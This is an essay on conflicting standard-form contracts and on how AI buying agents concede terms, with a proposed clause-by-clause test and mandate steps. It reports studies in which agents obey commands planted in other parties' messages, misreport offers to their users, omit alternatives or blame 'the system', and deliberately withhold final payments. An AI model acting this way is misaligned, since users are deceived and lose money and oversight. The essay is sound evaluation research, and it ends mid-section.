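Ostas and Darr also question whether the old rule is as predictable as it looks. If a court finds no contract after one company has performed only part of the deal, it still has to order each side to return what it received or work out some other adjustment.

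### Relying on default rules

Ostas and Darr judge the rules by how well they respect what the parties chose, reduce the cost of making deals and keep the law stable. They think the code's current section on conflicting forms does badly on all three. If a company's clause governs only some of the time, depending on who sent which document first, the company has to read every order and invoice and authorise somebody to argue about them. It also loses the benefit of having one set of terms for all its customers.

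Their redraft would remove most of that uncertainty. The contract would contain the terms the parties actually agreed on and any that appear in both forms, and default rules and trade customs would fill in the rest. A company could still insist on an unusual term, but it would have to state conspicuously that it would not deal without it, then hold back the goods or refuse delivery until the other side expressly agreed. Shipping or accepting the goods would never count as agreement to the term.

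The redraft could also make forms shorter. Careful lawyers now copy the code's default rules into a company's form because a term in the form is harder for the other side to displace. Under the redraft, they would have no reason to do this.

For small orders, Ostas and Darr are optimistic in expecting companies to negotiate where a different term would suit them both. They argue that a reasonable exclusion should be easy to agree on, but moving the sensor sale from full liability to the cap saves $190 in all, which might not pay for an hour of one lawyer's time. The companies would probably leave the default rule in place and accept a joint cost of $600.

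Under the present code, companies also have a defensive reason to send hostile forms. Griffee (2010), in *Explaining Adversarial Boilerplate Language in the Battle of the Forms*, uses game theory to show that a drafter should make acceptance expressly conditional on its own terms, because its client then gets terms no worse than the default rules. The sensor buyer risks being bound by the seller's exclusion if it leaves out that language, and gets close to full compensation if it includes it. If both companies include it, they get the default rules, and neither gains by softening its form alone.

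### Enforcing the fairer form

In *The 'Battle of the Forms'*, Victor Goldberg argues that the mirror-image rule, the code and the proposed revisions all give drafters too little reason to consider the other side's concerns. To reward the company that makes its form less one-sided, he proposes a best-shot rule, under which a court would compare the two forms and enforce the fairer one as a whole.

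Goldberg calls this a variant of final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits one offer and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. An extreme offer is risky because it makes the other side's offer more likely to win. In 2021, Australia adopted this method as the default for settling disputes between digital platforms and news outlets over payment for news.

In the sensor sale, a court choosing between a total exclusion and full liability might well prefer the buyer's form, leaving the seller with an expected cost of $600. If the seller had written a $35,000 cap instead, the court would have been much more likely to choose its form, under which its expected cost would have been $340. The rule is attractive because it gives the seller a reason to write the cap even if no buyer ever reads the form, as long as the seller's lawyer expects that a judge might.

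Ben-Shahar's 2004 paper proposes a version called the reasonable-shot rule, under which the court picks the form with the more efficient terms. Ben-Shahar thinks the two forms might then converge until no conflict remained. The *International Review of Law and Economics* published the paper in 2005, followed by Monti's *A Comment on 'An Ex-Ante View of the Battle of the Forms'* (2005).

Research on arbitration gives some reason to doubt the convergence. *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* found that final-offer arbitration alone doesn't make the two sides' offers converge, and proposed combining it with ordinary arbitration so that they would. The comparison is imperfect because the paper's model treats one side's gain as the other's loss, as in a dispute over wages, while a better liability clause can benefit both companies.

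The sensor figures suggest that the forms would partly converge. Both companies would have reason to propose a cap between $12,500 and $87,500, since a form outside that range would lose to one inside it. But the seller might propose $13,000 and the buyer $80,000. Both caps lead to testing and spare stock, at a joint cost of $410. They differ only in who pays, with the seller's expected cost at $252 under the lower cap and $360 under the higher one. A court looking only for the more efficient form would have no basis for choosing. Goldberg's fairness test could decide between them, although judges might disagree about what is fair.

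A more serious problem is that the court has to know the figures. Suppose it wrongly believed that testing cost $500. It would put the joint cost at $900 under full liability and $850 under the exclusion, so it would enforce the exclusion, which is actually the worse clause. The seller knows the true cost of testing but wouldn't want to correct the error.

Judging forms as a whole can be abused in another way. A seller could write generous clauses on delivery, returns and liability, then add one that gives the buyer only two days to report a fault. If the form were still the fairer of the two overall, the court would enforce the two-day limit along with everything else. The knock-out rule avoids this problem when the buyer's form contains a conflicting deadline, because it removes only the clauses that conflict.

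The choice could also make settlement harder. In bargaining experiments, final-offer arbitration has repeatedly led to more disputes than conventional arbitration, perhaps because each side can hope to win outright. Nobody has tested whether the same would happen with standard terms.

### Penalty defaults

All the rules discussed so far depend on facts that one company knows and the other doesn't. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner proposed using default rules to bring those facts out. They argued that the law should sometimes supply a term the parties would not have chosen, so that the company it hurts has to speak up and negotiate a different one. They called this a penalty default.

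Their best-known example is the limit on damages for unforeseeable losses, which goes back to *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill's crankshaft broke, and a carrier was late delivering it to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The carrier didn't have to pay for the profits the mill lost during the delay, because it had no reason to know that the mill couldn't run until the new shaft arrived. A customer who would suffer unusually large losses from a breach therefore has a reason to say so before making the contract.

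Disclosure helps because sellers often can't tell one buyer from another. Craswell describes how full liability can make small buyers subsidise large ones if everybody pays the same price. The sensor seller might have ten customers, nine of whom would lose $10,000 from a failure and one of whom would lose $100,000. If the seller is fully liable to all of them and can't tell them apart, it tests every order. Testing costs $200 an order and compensation averages $76, so the seller has to add $276 to each price. Without testing, a small buyer's expected loss would be only $200, so it pays $76 too much to cover the large buyer's risk.

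If the default rule limited liability to $10,000, the seller could leave the small orders untested and add $200 to their price. The large buyer would want more protection and would have to ask for it. The seller could then test that one order and charge accordingly, and the two might agree on the $35,000 cap.

The large buyer may still not tell the seller how badly it needs working sensors. If there are few other suppliers, the seller could respond by raising the price by far more than the extra protection costs. The buyer could reasonably prefer to keep spare stock instead.

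Scholars also disagree about whether contract law contains any penalty defaults. Eric Posner has argued that it doesn't. Griffee thinks it contains at least one, the code's rule on consequential damages, which compensate for knock-on losses such as those from a stopped production line. The rule applies when forms conflict, but most companies exclude such damages from contracts they fully negotiate. This shows that most parties don't want the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule leads them to share useful information. When two unread forms cancel out, the seller is liable even though neither company has told the other anything.

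### How companies handle conflicting forms

Daniel Keating's *Exploring the Battle of the Forms in Action* (2000) reports what companies do in practice, based on interviews with representatives of 25 companies that buy and sell goods. At 19 of them, the information came from lawyers. Keating used no fixed questionnaire. He condensed about 280 pages of transcripts into a summary of about 23 pages, nine of which cover how the interviewees reacted to proposals for reform.

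Keating concluded that companies had adapted fairly well to standard forms, that conflicts between forms were relatively uncommon and that the code needed no major reform. Some companies avoided such conflicts by signing a master agreement, which sets the terms for a series of later orders. Others talked of putting favourable terms in their forms to counteract someone else's.

These findings make the problem look less urgent than the academic literature suggests, but Katz, in *On the use of practitioner surveys in commercial law research*, urges scepticism because free-form interviews can let both the researcher and the interviewee find what they already believe. Keating had to leave out most of the transcripts, and someone with different views might have kept other parts. Katz would want a more conventional study, with figures others could tabulate, before relying on the results.

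Katz's example is Keating's claim that powerful companies use standard forms to impose bad terms on weaker ones. Interviewees agreed, but Katz thinks the economics are wrong. A company with market power wants its product to be worth as much as possible to the customer, because it can then charge more. In the sensor sale, a monopolist that insisted on the exclusion would save $340 but make its product worth $780 less to an informed buyer. It would earn more by offering the cap and raising the price. Standard terms are cheap to use, which appeals to competitive firms as much as to monopolists.

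The argument is convincing as long as buyers know the terms. If they don't, the monopolist can save the $340 and keep its price the same, and so can a competitive firm.

Craswell also points out that Keating asked how companies make contracts, so his interviews can't show whether the code's terms are better or worse than those in the forms. To find that out, a researcher would have to measure whether sellers that exclude liability make worse products, what precautions buyers take and how prices vary with the risk. The sensor calculation uses invented figures for these things.

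Master agreements may not end the dispute over one-sided terms either. Craswell expects some courts and scholars who object to such terms in exchanged forms to object to them in a single signed document too. Craswell thinks these objections are misguided but could still influence judges. In England, at least, a court upheld Panasonic's signed conditions.

### When agents can read and redraft

Reading and negotiating terms has always been expensive compared with what is at stake in a small order. If AI agents can do both for a few cents, several of these arguments lead to different conclusions.

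A seller can then charge for the cap. The seller's agent could offer the sensors at $50 with the exclusion or at $51.25 with the $35,000 cap. The second offer costs the buyer $500 more in total but reduces its other expected costs by $780. The seller collects the extra $500 for taking on $340 in expected costs. A buyer's agent that read both offers and knew its user's likely losses would choose the second.

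The main practical objection to Ostas and Darr's redraft also loses its force when negotiation is cheap. A saving of $190 doesn't justify calling a lawyer, but it easily justifies a few messages between agents. Ostas and Darr note, however, that head office uses standard forms to restrict what junior staff can agree to, as well as to save drafting time. Companies may still want similar limits on what agents can settle, and one that wouldn't let a sales clerk rewrite its liability clause will probably hesitate to let software do it 12,000 times in a weekend.

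The lawyers in the Credit Slips study described a habit of copying old clauses, which agents could either break or entrench. They might entrench it because language models learn from existing documents, so an agent asked for a typical supply contract may reproduce the usual exclusion.

The agents can't get private information by reading the terms. The buyer's agent can study every clause in the seller's form without learning that 2% of the seller's orders fail. Suppose the seller's agent falsely claims that the rate is already 0.4%. At that rate, the exclusion costs the buyer only $210 and the cap would reduce this to $70, so the buyer would pay no more than $140 for the cap. The seller needs at least $340 for it, so a deal that would have saved the two companies $440 falls through.

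If the sensors really fail only 0.4% of the time, the seller would expect to pay out just $140 under the cap. The buyer's agent can therefore test the claim by offering to buy the cap for around that price. If the seller refuses, the buyer has some reason to doubt the failure rate.

Sellers may respond to better readers by writing clauses that are harder to evaluate. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, Hoffman considers what businesses will do as consumers use AI to dispute their contracts. They could write longer, more exact terms, since drafting is cheaper and ambiguity is riskier. They could also write vaguer terms, because AI is good at attacking a clear rule but much worse at arguing about facts that only the business has. Hoffman guesses that they will combine vague grounds for refusing a claim with strict procedural conditions for making one.

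The same could happen between companies. The sensor seller could replace its exclusion with a promise to pay "reasonable compensation" for units that its own engineers find defective, provided the buyer reports the fault within five days. An AI agent would be good at meeting the deadline, but it would be no better than a person at knowing what the engineers had found, and it would struggle to put a price on the promise.

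Bargaining power still matters, though it may affect the price instead of the other terms. In Ben-Shahar's account, bargaining power determines how the parties divide the gain, while the non-price terms make that gain as large as possible. If the seller is the only supplier of these sensors and the buyer's agent understands the terms, the seller can offer the cap and charge nearly $1.95 a sensor for it, leaving the buyer almost none of the benefit. Agents could also spend a lot of effort arguing over whether the cap should be $13,000 or $80,000, even though the choice wouldn't reduce the joint cost.

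Agents also don't make it much easier for a court to apply the best-shot or reasonable-shot rule. They could record estimates of testing costs and likely losses when they make the deal, but each would have reason to record figures that favoured its user. If agents wrote a new form for every order, other companies would learn little about their own forms from a ruling that one form was reasonable. Courts could at least gain experience with a printed form that a seller had used for ten years.

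The gains from agents being able to read terms easily also depend on what the buyer's agent is instructed to do. If its only instruction is to get a good price, it will choose the sensors at $50 and report that it saved its user $500. If the agent doesn't mention the exclusion, the buyer has no reason to keep spare stock and faces an expected loss of $2,000.

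## Testing what AI agents concede when they bargain

A buyer's agent that chooses the $50 sensors and leaves the exclusion out of its report has made a silent concession, even though it followed its instructions. An agent can end up doing this in six main ways:

- It optimises price alone. The agent compares $50 with $51.25 and gives the liability clause no weight.
- It takes the first acceptable offer. Once one seller's quote fits the budget, the agent stops looking for a seller with better terms.
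- It reveals its user's limit. A seller that learns the buyer would put up with arbitration has no reason to leave the clause out.
- It yields to a stronger model, which bargains better for the other side.
- It defers to text in the other side's message, such as a line claiming that every customer accepts these terms.
- It omits terms from its report to the user.

Researchers have tested all six in some form, but mostly in bargaining over price, and often with models that newer ones have since replaced.

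### Price and the first acceptable offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study trade between AI agents. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted certain items plus one or two extras, such as live music or outdoor seating, and a purchase that lacked any of these was worth nothing to them. The commercial models did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items, so they must have checked the extras too.

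But each customer's request had named the extras. If the sensor buyer listed "seller liable for faulty goods" next to the quantity, its agent would probably check that as well. An instruction to find 400 sensors at a good price doesn't mention liability.

Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive. Depending on the model and the market, agents chose it 60% to 100% of the time and seldom chose the third. If the proposals were identical, as the three businesses were in a companion test of whether agents favoured those at the top of a list, customers lost nothing when their agents took the first one.

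Another Microsoft experiment gives better evidence of harm. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers did worse, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents talked to more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals. If that is right, a sensor seller with harsh standard terms and a fast system could win orders from a slower seller with fair terms.

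Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automated but Risky Game* that agents settled early when haggling over price. Nine models bought from and sold to one another, negotiating over 50 products that spanned electronics, vehicles and property. Buyers had instructions to pay as little as possible and budgets ranging from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price. Those with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. The largest average discount exceeded the smallest by nearly nine percentage points, probably in part because a buyer with a small budget can only afford a deal at a low price.

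All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the first-proposal test on newer ones.

### Revealing limits and obeying planted text

The buyers in the haggling experiment also had instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it as soon as the seller asked. The seller then based its offers on that figure, and some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. The stronger models of the time, including GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did not overpay in this way.

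An agent could leak its user's limits on contract terms just as easily. If it says "My user would prefer to avoid arbitration," the seller learns that the user would accept arbitration.

Some agents go further and get the other side to reveal its limit. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT-led competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. The entry that captured the most value hid commands in its messages that made other agents disclose their bargaining positions. Whenever an agent then offered less than its disclosed position allowed, the entry asked, "how am I supposed to do that?"

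The entry that used this trick did not win the competition, because the ranking also counted how the other side felt about the negotiation, and the entry placed in the bottom 4% on that measure. The overall winner prepared at length before bargaining and had safeguards against leaking its plans. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then, so the competition shows what instructions can do to a weak model, and a current one might not obey the same commands.

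The Microsoft market already provides some evidence of improvement. Businesses there planted text in their own descriptions. Some invented awards or reviews, some warned of food poisoning at competitors, and some disguised commands as system instructions. The commands often redirected every payment from agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the strongest commands had some effect on Gemini.

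Standard terms are harder for an agent to handle than planted commands, because it can't ignore them. "By proceeding, the buyer accepts these terms" is an ordinary clause, and the lowest level of the Legal Context Protocol works this way. The agent has to treat the clause as a proposal with legal consequences, rather than obey it or filter it out.

Politeness may be a more common weakness. In the competition, agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but claimed less in each. Vaccaro and colleagues count the extra deals as a success, and in the tenancy and job negotiations those deals left warm agents better off overall. A buyer with ten possible suppliers has less use for an agent that avoids impasses, because the buyer can turn to another supplier if one negotiation fails.

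### Yielding to a stronger model

Zhu and colleagues also measured what a weaker model costs its user. They compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing of models, using DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as the baseline. Buyers with a weaker model paid 1.1% to 2.1% more, while sellers with a weaker model earned 7% to 14% less. The weaker models were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models, all now obsolete.

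Anthropic ran a more realistic experiment in December 2025, in which AI agents traded its employees' unwanted belongings. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded on the company's Slack without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

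Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker model cost a user more than a tenth of the average price. The same buyer got a broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

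The people with the weaker model, Haiku, mostly did not notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results.

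With only 28 people, that split can't rule out that some of them sensed a difference. But participants could spot a difference more easily than ordinary users could, because they saw the results of all four runs, while ordinary users see only one deal.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to whether items sold or for how much. That seems to contradict the MIT-led competition, where every agent used the same model and the instructions made a large difference. The most likely explanation is that the competitors had days to test and refine their instructions, while Anthropic's staff mentioned a preference in a short chat, which is closer to what most users will do.

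Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) suggests that the gap between models has persisted. Agents traded books for their users, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The sensor buyer's agent could have the same problem, because it can't know what a liability clause is worth unless someone tells it that a faulty batch would cost $100,000.

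### Contracts with more than a price

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested much fuller contracts, using Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all set to reason at length. Newer models have appeared since, but these are far closer to current ones than any in the 2025 studies.

In the main setting, a customer and a catering supplier bargained in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds. Their contract covered 11 weeks, which alternated between payment and production. It had to state the prices, deliveries and payments, and the agents could add any other terms. Ingredient prices could change, food could spoil and deliveries could go missing, and only the supplier knew how likely these problems were. A separate model translated each finished contract into a formal version, and the researchers used that version to calculate each side's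 expected gain if both complied.

The three models negotiated with each other in every combination, three times in each of six environments. Of these 162 negotiations, 159 ended in a contract. In 24 of the 159, or 15.1%, an agent accepted a deal that left its side worse off than no deal.

Uncertainty about supply caused most of the models' failures. In four of the environments, all nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the two with the most uncertain supply, only three pairings did so in one and seven in the other. A simple rule-based negotiator, which opened with high demands and lowered them as the deadline approached, generally got better contracts than the models. It did so without either side revealing private information, so the models missed good deals that were available.

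#### Missing clauses

None of the contracts contained a contingency clause, such as a right to pay less after a short delivery or to receive the missing goods later. Like a liability clause, a contingency clause settles who bears the cost when something goes wrong. The models wrote such clauses when the researchers' instructions encouraged it. Otherwise they settled only the price, quantities and dates.

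The extra clauses barely improved the chance that the supplier could keep to the contract, or the share of situations the contract covered. A sensor buyer that checked only whether its contract had a liability clause could likewise be falsely reassured.

In a real sale, leaving a clause out isn't always a concession, because default rules fill the gap. Those rules are much better for the sensor buyer than the seller's exclusion, so if the seller's agent forgets to attach the exclusion, the omission hurts the seller. Sajja and Zimmermann had no courts or default rules behind their contracts, so their results can't show which side an omission would hurt.

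#### Better offers refused and promises nobody could keep

Agents also turned down better offers than the ones they eventually accepted. On a measure of regret that compares the final contract with earlier workable offers, models scored between 0% and 27.8% as customers and between 13.7% and 31.5% as suppliers. This is almost the reverse of the bias towards first proposals in the Microsoft market. Newer models may bargain for longer and lose track of earlier offers, but the two experiments are too different to tell.

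When the models acted as suppliers, between 11% and 31% of the contracts they proposed were not feasible, depending on the model. A promise that the user can't keep is a concession too, because the user is liable for breaking it. If the sensor seller's agent guaranteed delivery by Friday without checking the stock, and there wasn't enough, the seller would find out when the buyer claimed damages for a stopped production line.

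The researchers then had the models carry out 180 ready-made contracts with a partner that complied as long as they did. Told only to maximise their gains, the models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, when acting as the customer, and typically withheld the last payment once all the goods had arrived. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classed about 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

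A user may be as unaware of an agent withholding money as of it making a concession. If the sensor buyer's agent withheld part of the $20,000, the law would treat the breach as the buyer's, and the buyer would owe the money and perhaps interest. Forbidding breaches and telling the agents that they would deal with the same partner again cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines another setting where agents can bargain over the form of the contract, a supply chain in which one side has private information. It compares the agents' choices with a theoretical equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given what it can infer about the other. This comparison shows whether an agent got only a small share of the gains or accepted a contract that left it worse off than no deal would have. The paper also points out that firms use agents to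 negotiate with suppliers too small to justify a human negotiator, so one systematic error can spread across many contracts.

### Contract review and drafting

Models can find a one-sided clause when told to look for one. *RCBSF* (2026) presents a system in which one agent reviews a contract and issues instructions, and a second agent rewrites the text until it meets those instructions. In a worked example, the contract makes a service provider cover "any and all claims" against its client, whatever the cause. The first agent flags the liability as excessive and calls for a limit equal to the previous 12 months' fees. The second agent's first draft omits the limit, and an internal check rejects it. The final version includes the limit and excludes all indirect and consequential loss.

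That result is good for the provider, but for the client it is very close to the clause that hurts the sensor buyer. If the sensor contract had the same wording and this order was the buyer's only one that year, the seller would owe at most $20,000. The buyer might get less, because much of its $100,000 loss would probably count as consequential. A reviewing agent therefore has to take into account which party it represents, because aiming for "standard" or "balanced" wording could make its own user's position worse.

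The example is also an easier task than buying sensors, because the whole assignment was to find bad clauses. A purchasing agent has to find a product, compare prices and place an order, and the terms are an attachment. Even if it can review them, it may not do so unless asked.

The software-licence negotiations that Gervais and Nay ran come closer to that situation, since their agents had goals but no checklist of clauses. Every session ended in agreement, and the catering experiment produced 159 contracts out of a possible 162, which suggests that agents are very reluctant to walk away. Some older models did walk away often, including GPT-4o-mini and o3, which had low deal rates in the haggling experiment. When a buyer can't change the posted terms, refusing the deal may be its only protection, and an agent that nearly always agrees won't use it.

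### What the agent tells its user

A user can cope with a bad term, for example by keeping spare stock, if the agent reports it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on whether agents report accurately. It covers 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven bargaining games. In half the runs, one side had a user, played by another model, who could discuss the deal with the agent and had to approve it. The user could not see the messages between the two agents.

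In 13% of the runs with a user, the agent misreported the negotiation to its user or left out an important alternative. In one type of case, the agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Another agent urged its user to accept, claiming the seller would not go any lower, though the seller had never said so.

The rate of misreporting varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that got Anthropic's staff the worse deals, misreported in 46% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 and two Qwen models did so in about 15%, and the other four models in under 5%, with GPT-5.6 Terra lowest at 1.3%. The fault has nearly disappeared in some newer models but persists in others. Misreporting also didn't benefit users, since it had almost no correlation with the result of the negotiation.

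Agents with a user did get 13.7% more on average, largely because the user gave them useful information. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of runs, compared with 2.9% for agents without a user. One user described a target as "not a hard minimum", and the agent then told the other side that it was non-negotiable. By contrast, many of the buyers in the 2025 haggling experiment had revealed their users' limits.

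Even when the user only ever replied "I'll leave it to you", agents misled or wrongly pressured that user in 8.6% of runs. One agent promised its user it would make a counter-offer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

These results weaken the case for treating user approval as a safeguard. The simulated users approved every deal that had an arbitration clause, but they knew only what the agent told them about the deal. Someone who approves "400 sensors, $20,000, confirmed" has not meaningfully approved an arbitration clause.

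The figures don't directly measure silent concessions. Pan and colleagues counted the alternatives that agents left out, such as another available offer, and their games had no standard terms to omit. The users were simulated, and another model judged the transcripts. Agents could well omit clauses more often than offers, because an agent may report every offer correctly and still treat the terms as too minor to mention.

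*Choose Your Agent* (2026) studies the choice to delegate with human participants. In each game, players could bargain for themselves or use AI help, which came in three forms: an adviser that recommended a move, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate that acted alone. Only the delegate could concede something before the player knew, because the player could read its reasons but could not veto its decision.

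The study takes its comparison groups without AI from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), by Crystal Qian and colleagues. Pan and colleagues group that paper with experiments in which each agent bargains for itself, so it is less relevant to what an agent concedes on someone else's behalf or leaves out of a report.

### What price experiments show about clauses

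Several faults that agents showed in the price experiments would probably affect other terms too. An agent that stops at the first affordable quote never sees the next seller's liability clause. An agent that reveals its user's budget could also reveal that the user would accept arbitration. There is little reason to expect a weaker model that bargains badly over the price of a bicycle to do better on an indemnity.

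The size of the effect does not carry over from price to contract terms. Paying 2% too much for the sensors would cost the buyer $400, while an exclusion the buyer doesn't know about costs it $2,000 on average.

Obeying a budget also doesn't show that an agent would obey a ban on arbitration. Six of the nine models in the haggling experiment exceeded their budget less than 3% of the time, but checking a budget only requires comparing two numbers. To obey the ban, an agent has to recognise an arbitration clause in any wording, even one that never uses the word "arbitration", such as "a sole expert appointed by the seller's trade association shall finally determine all disputes".

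Price is also zero-sum, so a tougher agent does better if it still gets a deal. But both companies can gain from replacing the liability exclusion with the $35,000 cap at a slightly higher price. An agent that resisted every clause as it would a price rise could miss that trade.

The biggest difference is how soon a mistake becomes visible. Users see the price at once, though even then Anthropic's staff didn't notice when they got a worse one. With a failure rate of 2%, a sensor buyer could place 50 orders before the exclusion mattered. Until then, low prices would make its agent look like a good negotiator.

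### A clause-by-clause test

*TERMS-Bench* (2026) aims to diagnose how AI agents negotiate, not only how often they reach a deal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) evaluates personal agents under pressure over privacy and consent. A test for silent concessions would need to trace individual clauses from the seller's form to the report the user receives.

A test could use the sensor sale. The buyer's agent would have to order 400 sensors, and a scripted seller would reply with a confirmation that is identical in every run except for one clause. With a scripted seller, any change in the result would come from the clause or the buyer's agent. The script would also drop the clause if the agent objected, to show how often asking would have been enough to remove it.

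The researchers would vary four things:

- the subject of the clause, which could be liability, arbitration, the deadline for reporting faults, price changes before delivery, substitute goods or automatic renewal;
- its content, either harmful to the buyer or harmless;
- its position, either in the seller's message or deep in a 30-page attachment;
- the agent's instructions, which would mention only the price, ask it to protect the buyer's interests, or name the clause to avoid.

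The test includes harmless versions to catch agents that raise an alarm over every clause. Such an agent would never concede silently, but its user would soon stop reading the alarms. Running each of the 72 combinations 100 times, as Pan and colleagues did for each game and model, would take 7,200 runs per model. If an agent conceded silently in 10% of the runs for one combination, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

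For each harmful clause, the researchers would record how the agent responded and whether it told its user.

| Agent's response | Told the user | Did not tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Objected | No concession, or an open one if it later gave way | User unaware of a dispute over the terms |
| Went ahead without comment | Open concession | Silent concession |
| Accepted the terms in writing | Open concession | Silent concession that is harder to undo |

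Written acceptance needs its own row because it can cost the buyer the protection of the knock-out rule.

It is hard to decide whether the agent "told the user", because a report that attaches all 30 pages technically discloses everything. A better test would be to give the report to someone who hasn't seen the contract and ask a practical question, such as whether the buyer could sue in court if the sensors failed. Lawyers should also check a sample of the results, because a model acting as judge might overlook the same clauses as the agent.

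A second part of the test would measure whether the agent can weigh a clause against the price. The agent would receive the failure rate, the size of the loss and the cost of each precaution, then choose between two offers. One would always be $50 a sensor with the exclusion. The other would include the $35,000 cap and cost either $51.25 or $53 a sensor.

The cap is worth $1.95 a sensor to the buyer, so the agent should take it at $51.25 and refuse it at $53. An agent that considers only price will choose the exclusion both times, and one that rejects every exclusion will choose the cap both times. Only an agent that weighs what the cap is worth against the extra price will get both right.

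In the $53 case, choosing the exclusion is correct only if the buyer knows to keep spare stock. If the agent tells the buyer, the buyer's expected cost from failures is $850, including the stock. If the agent doesn't, the expected cost is $2,000, so leaving that one sentence out of the report costs the buyer $1,150 on average.

In another version, the agent would not be told that a failure costs $100,000, and the researchers would see whether it asked. They could then replace the scripted seller with weaker and stronger models, and finally bring in real buyers. The researchers would have to ask those buyers what they had agreed to, because Project Deal suggests that asking whether they were satisfied would reveal very little.

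## Instructing agents and designing protocols to protect users

Buying agents tend to check the requirements their instructions name and pass over the rest. A company that deploys one therefore has to name the clauses it cares about and decide in advance what they are worth. That takes five steps:

1. Rank the clauses by how much they could cost.
2. Put a price on the expensive ones.
3. Set refusals, and fallbacks for when the seller says no.
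4. Decide when the agent has to ask a person.
5. Require a report of every term the agent accepts.

### Ranking and pricing the clauses

The price of a clause is how much it changes the user's expected costs, including the cost of any precautions the user takes because of it. In the sensor sale, the seller's exclusion of liability costs the buyer $850 and the $35,000 cap costs it $70, so replacing the exclusion with the cap is worth up to $780 to the buyer.

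The arbitration clause matters far less. If 2% of orders fail, a quarter of those failures lead to a formal dispute, and arbitrating costs the buyer $4,000 more than going to court, the clause costs the buyer $20 an order on average. A buyer that told its agent never to accept arbitration would turn away good suppliers to save that amount.

A clause can also change how much another clause is worth. Suppose the seller agrees to the cap but adds a five-day deadline for reporting faults, and three-quarters of faults appear after the deadline. The seller now pays out on only a quarter of failures, or $8,750 per failure on average. Testing costs the seller $200 but would save it only $140, so it stops testing and the failure rate returns to 2%. The buyer's expected cost rises from $70 to $675. This seemingly administrative deadline removes $605 of the $780 that the cap was worth. The agent should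 therefore price the seller's form as a whole before deciding which clause to contest.

None of this needs precise figures, but somebody who knows what a stopped production line costs has to give the agent rough ones.

### When insisting pays

Suppose the sensor deal is worth $3,000 to the buyer before liability costs. If the buyer accepts the exclusion, the deal is worth $2,150, provided the buyer knows about the clause and keeps spare stock. If the buyer's agent insists on the cap instead, three things can happen.

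| Outcome of insisting | Chance | Worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The seller agrees to the cap | 60% | $2,930 |
| The seller refuses, and the buyer goes ahead with the exclusion | 30% | $2,150 |
| The seller walks away | 10% | $0 |

Insisting is worth $2,403 on average (0.6 × $2,930 + 0.3 × $2,150), which is $253 more than accepting the exclusion at once.

If the chance of winning the cap stays at 60%, insisting on it gains an average of 0.6 × $780, or $468. A lost deal costs $2,150, so insisting pays on average as long as the chance of losing the deal is below the break-even point of $468 ÷ $2,150, or about 22%.

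The 60% and 10% are guesses, and a company can replace them with figures from its own records. If its agent insisted in 100 deals and lost 10 of them, the true rate of loss would probably be between 5% and 17%, a range entirely below the break-even point.

The $0 in the table is a more doubtful figure. If another supplier sells the same sensors with the same exclusion for $52 each, losing the first deal costs the buyer only $800, and the break-even chance of the seller walking away is 58.5%. The seller agrees to the cap 60% of the time, so it can walk away at most 40% of the time, and the agent should always insist on the cap. But if losing the deal would also stop the factory for a day at a cost of $5,000, the break-even chance drops to 6.5% and the agent should accept the exclusion. The agent therefore needs to know about other suppliers and deadlines as well as clauses.

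The agent can also offer to pay for the cap. The seller needs at least $340 to accept it willingly. If the agent offers $500 whenever the seller refuses to grant the cap for free, and the seller accepts, the middle row of the table improves to $2,430 and the whole strategy to $2,487. Offering the $500 at the start is simpler and gives $2,430 with little risk of losing the deal. This beats insisting without a fallback if sellers take the money at least nine times in ten.

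### Writing the mandate

A mandate for this purchase might look like this:

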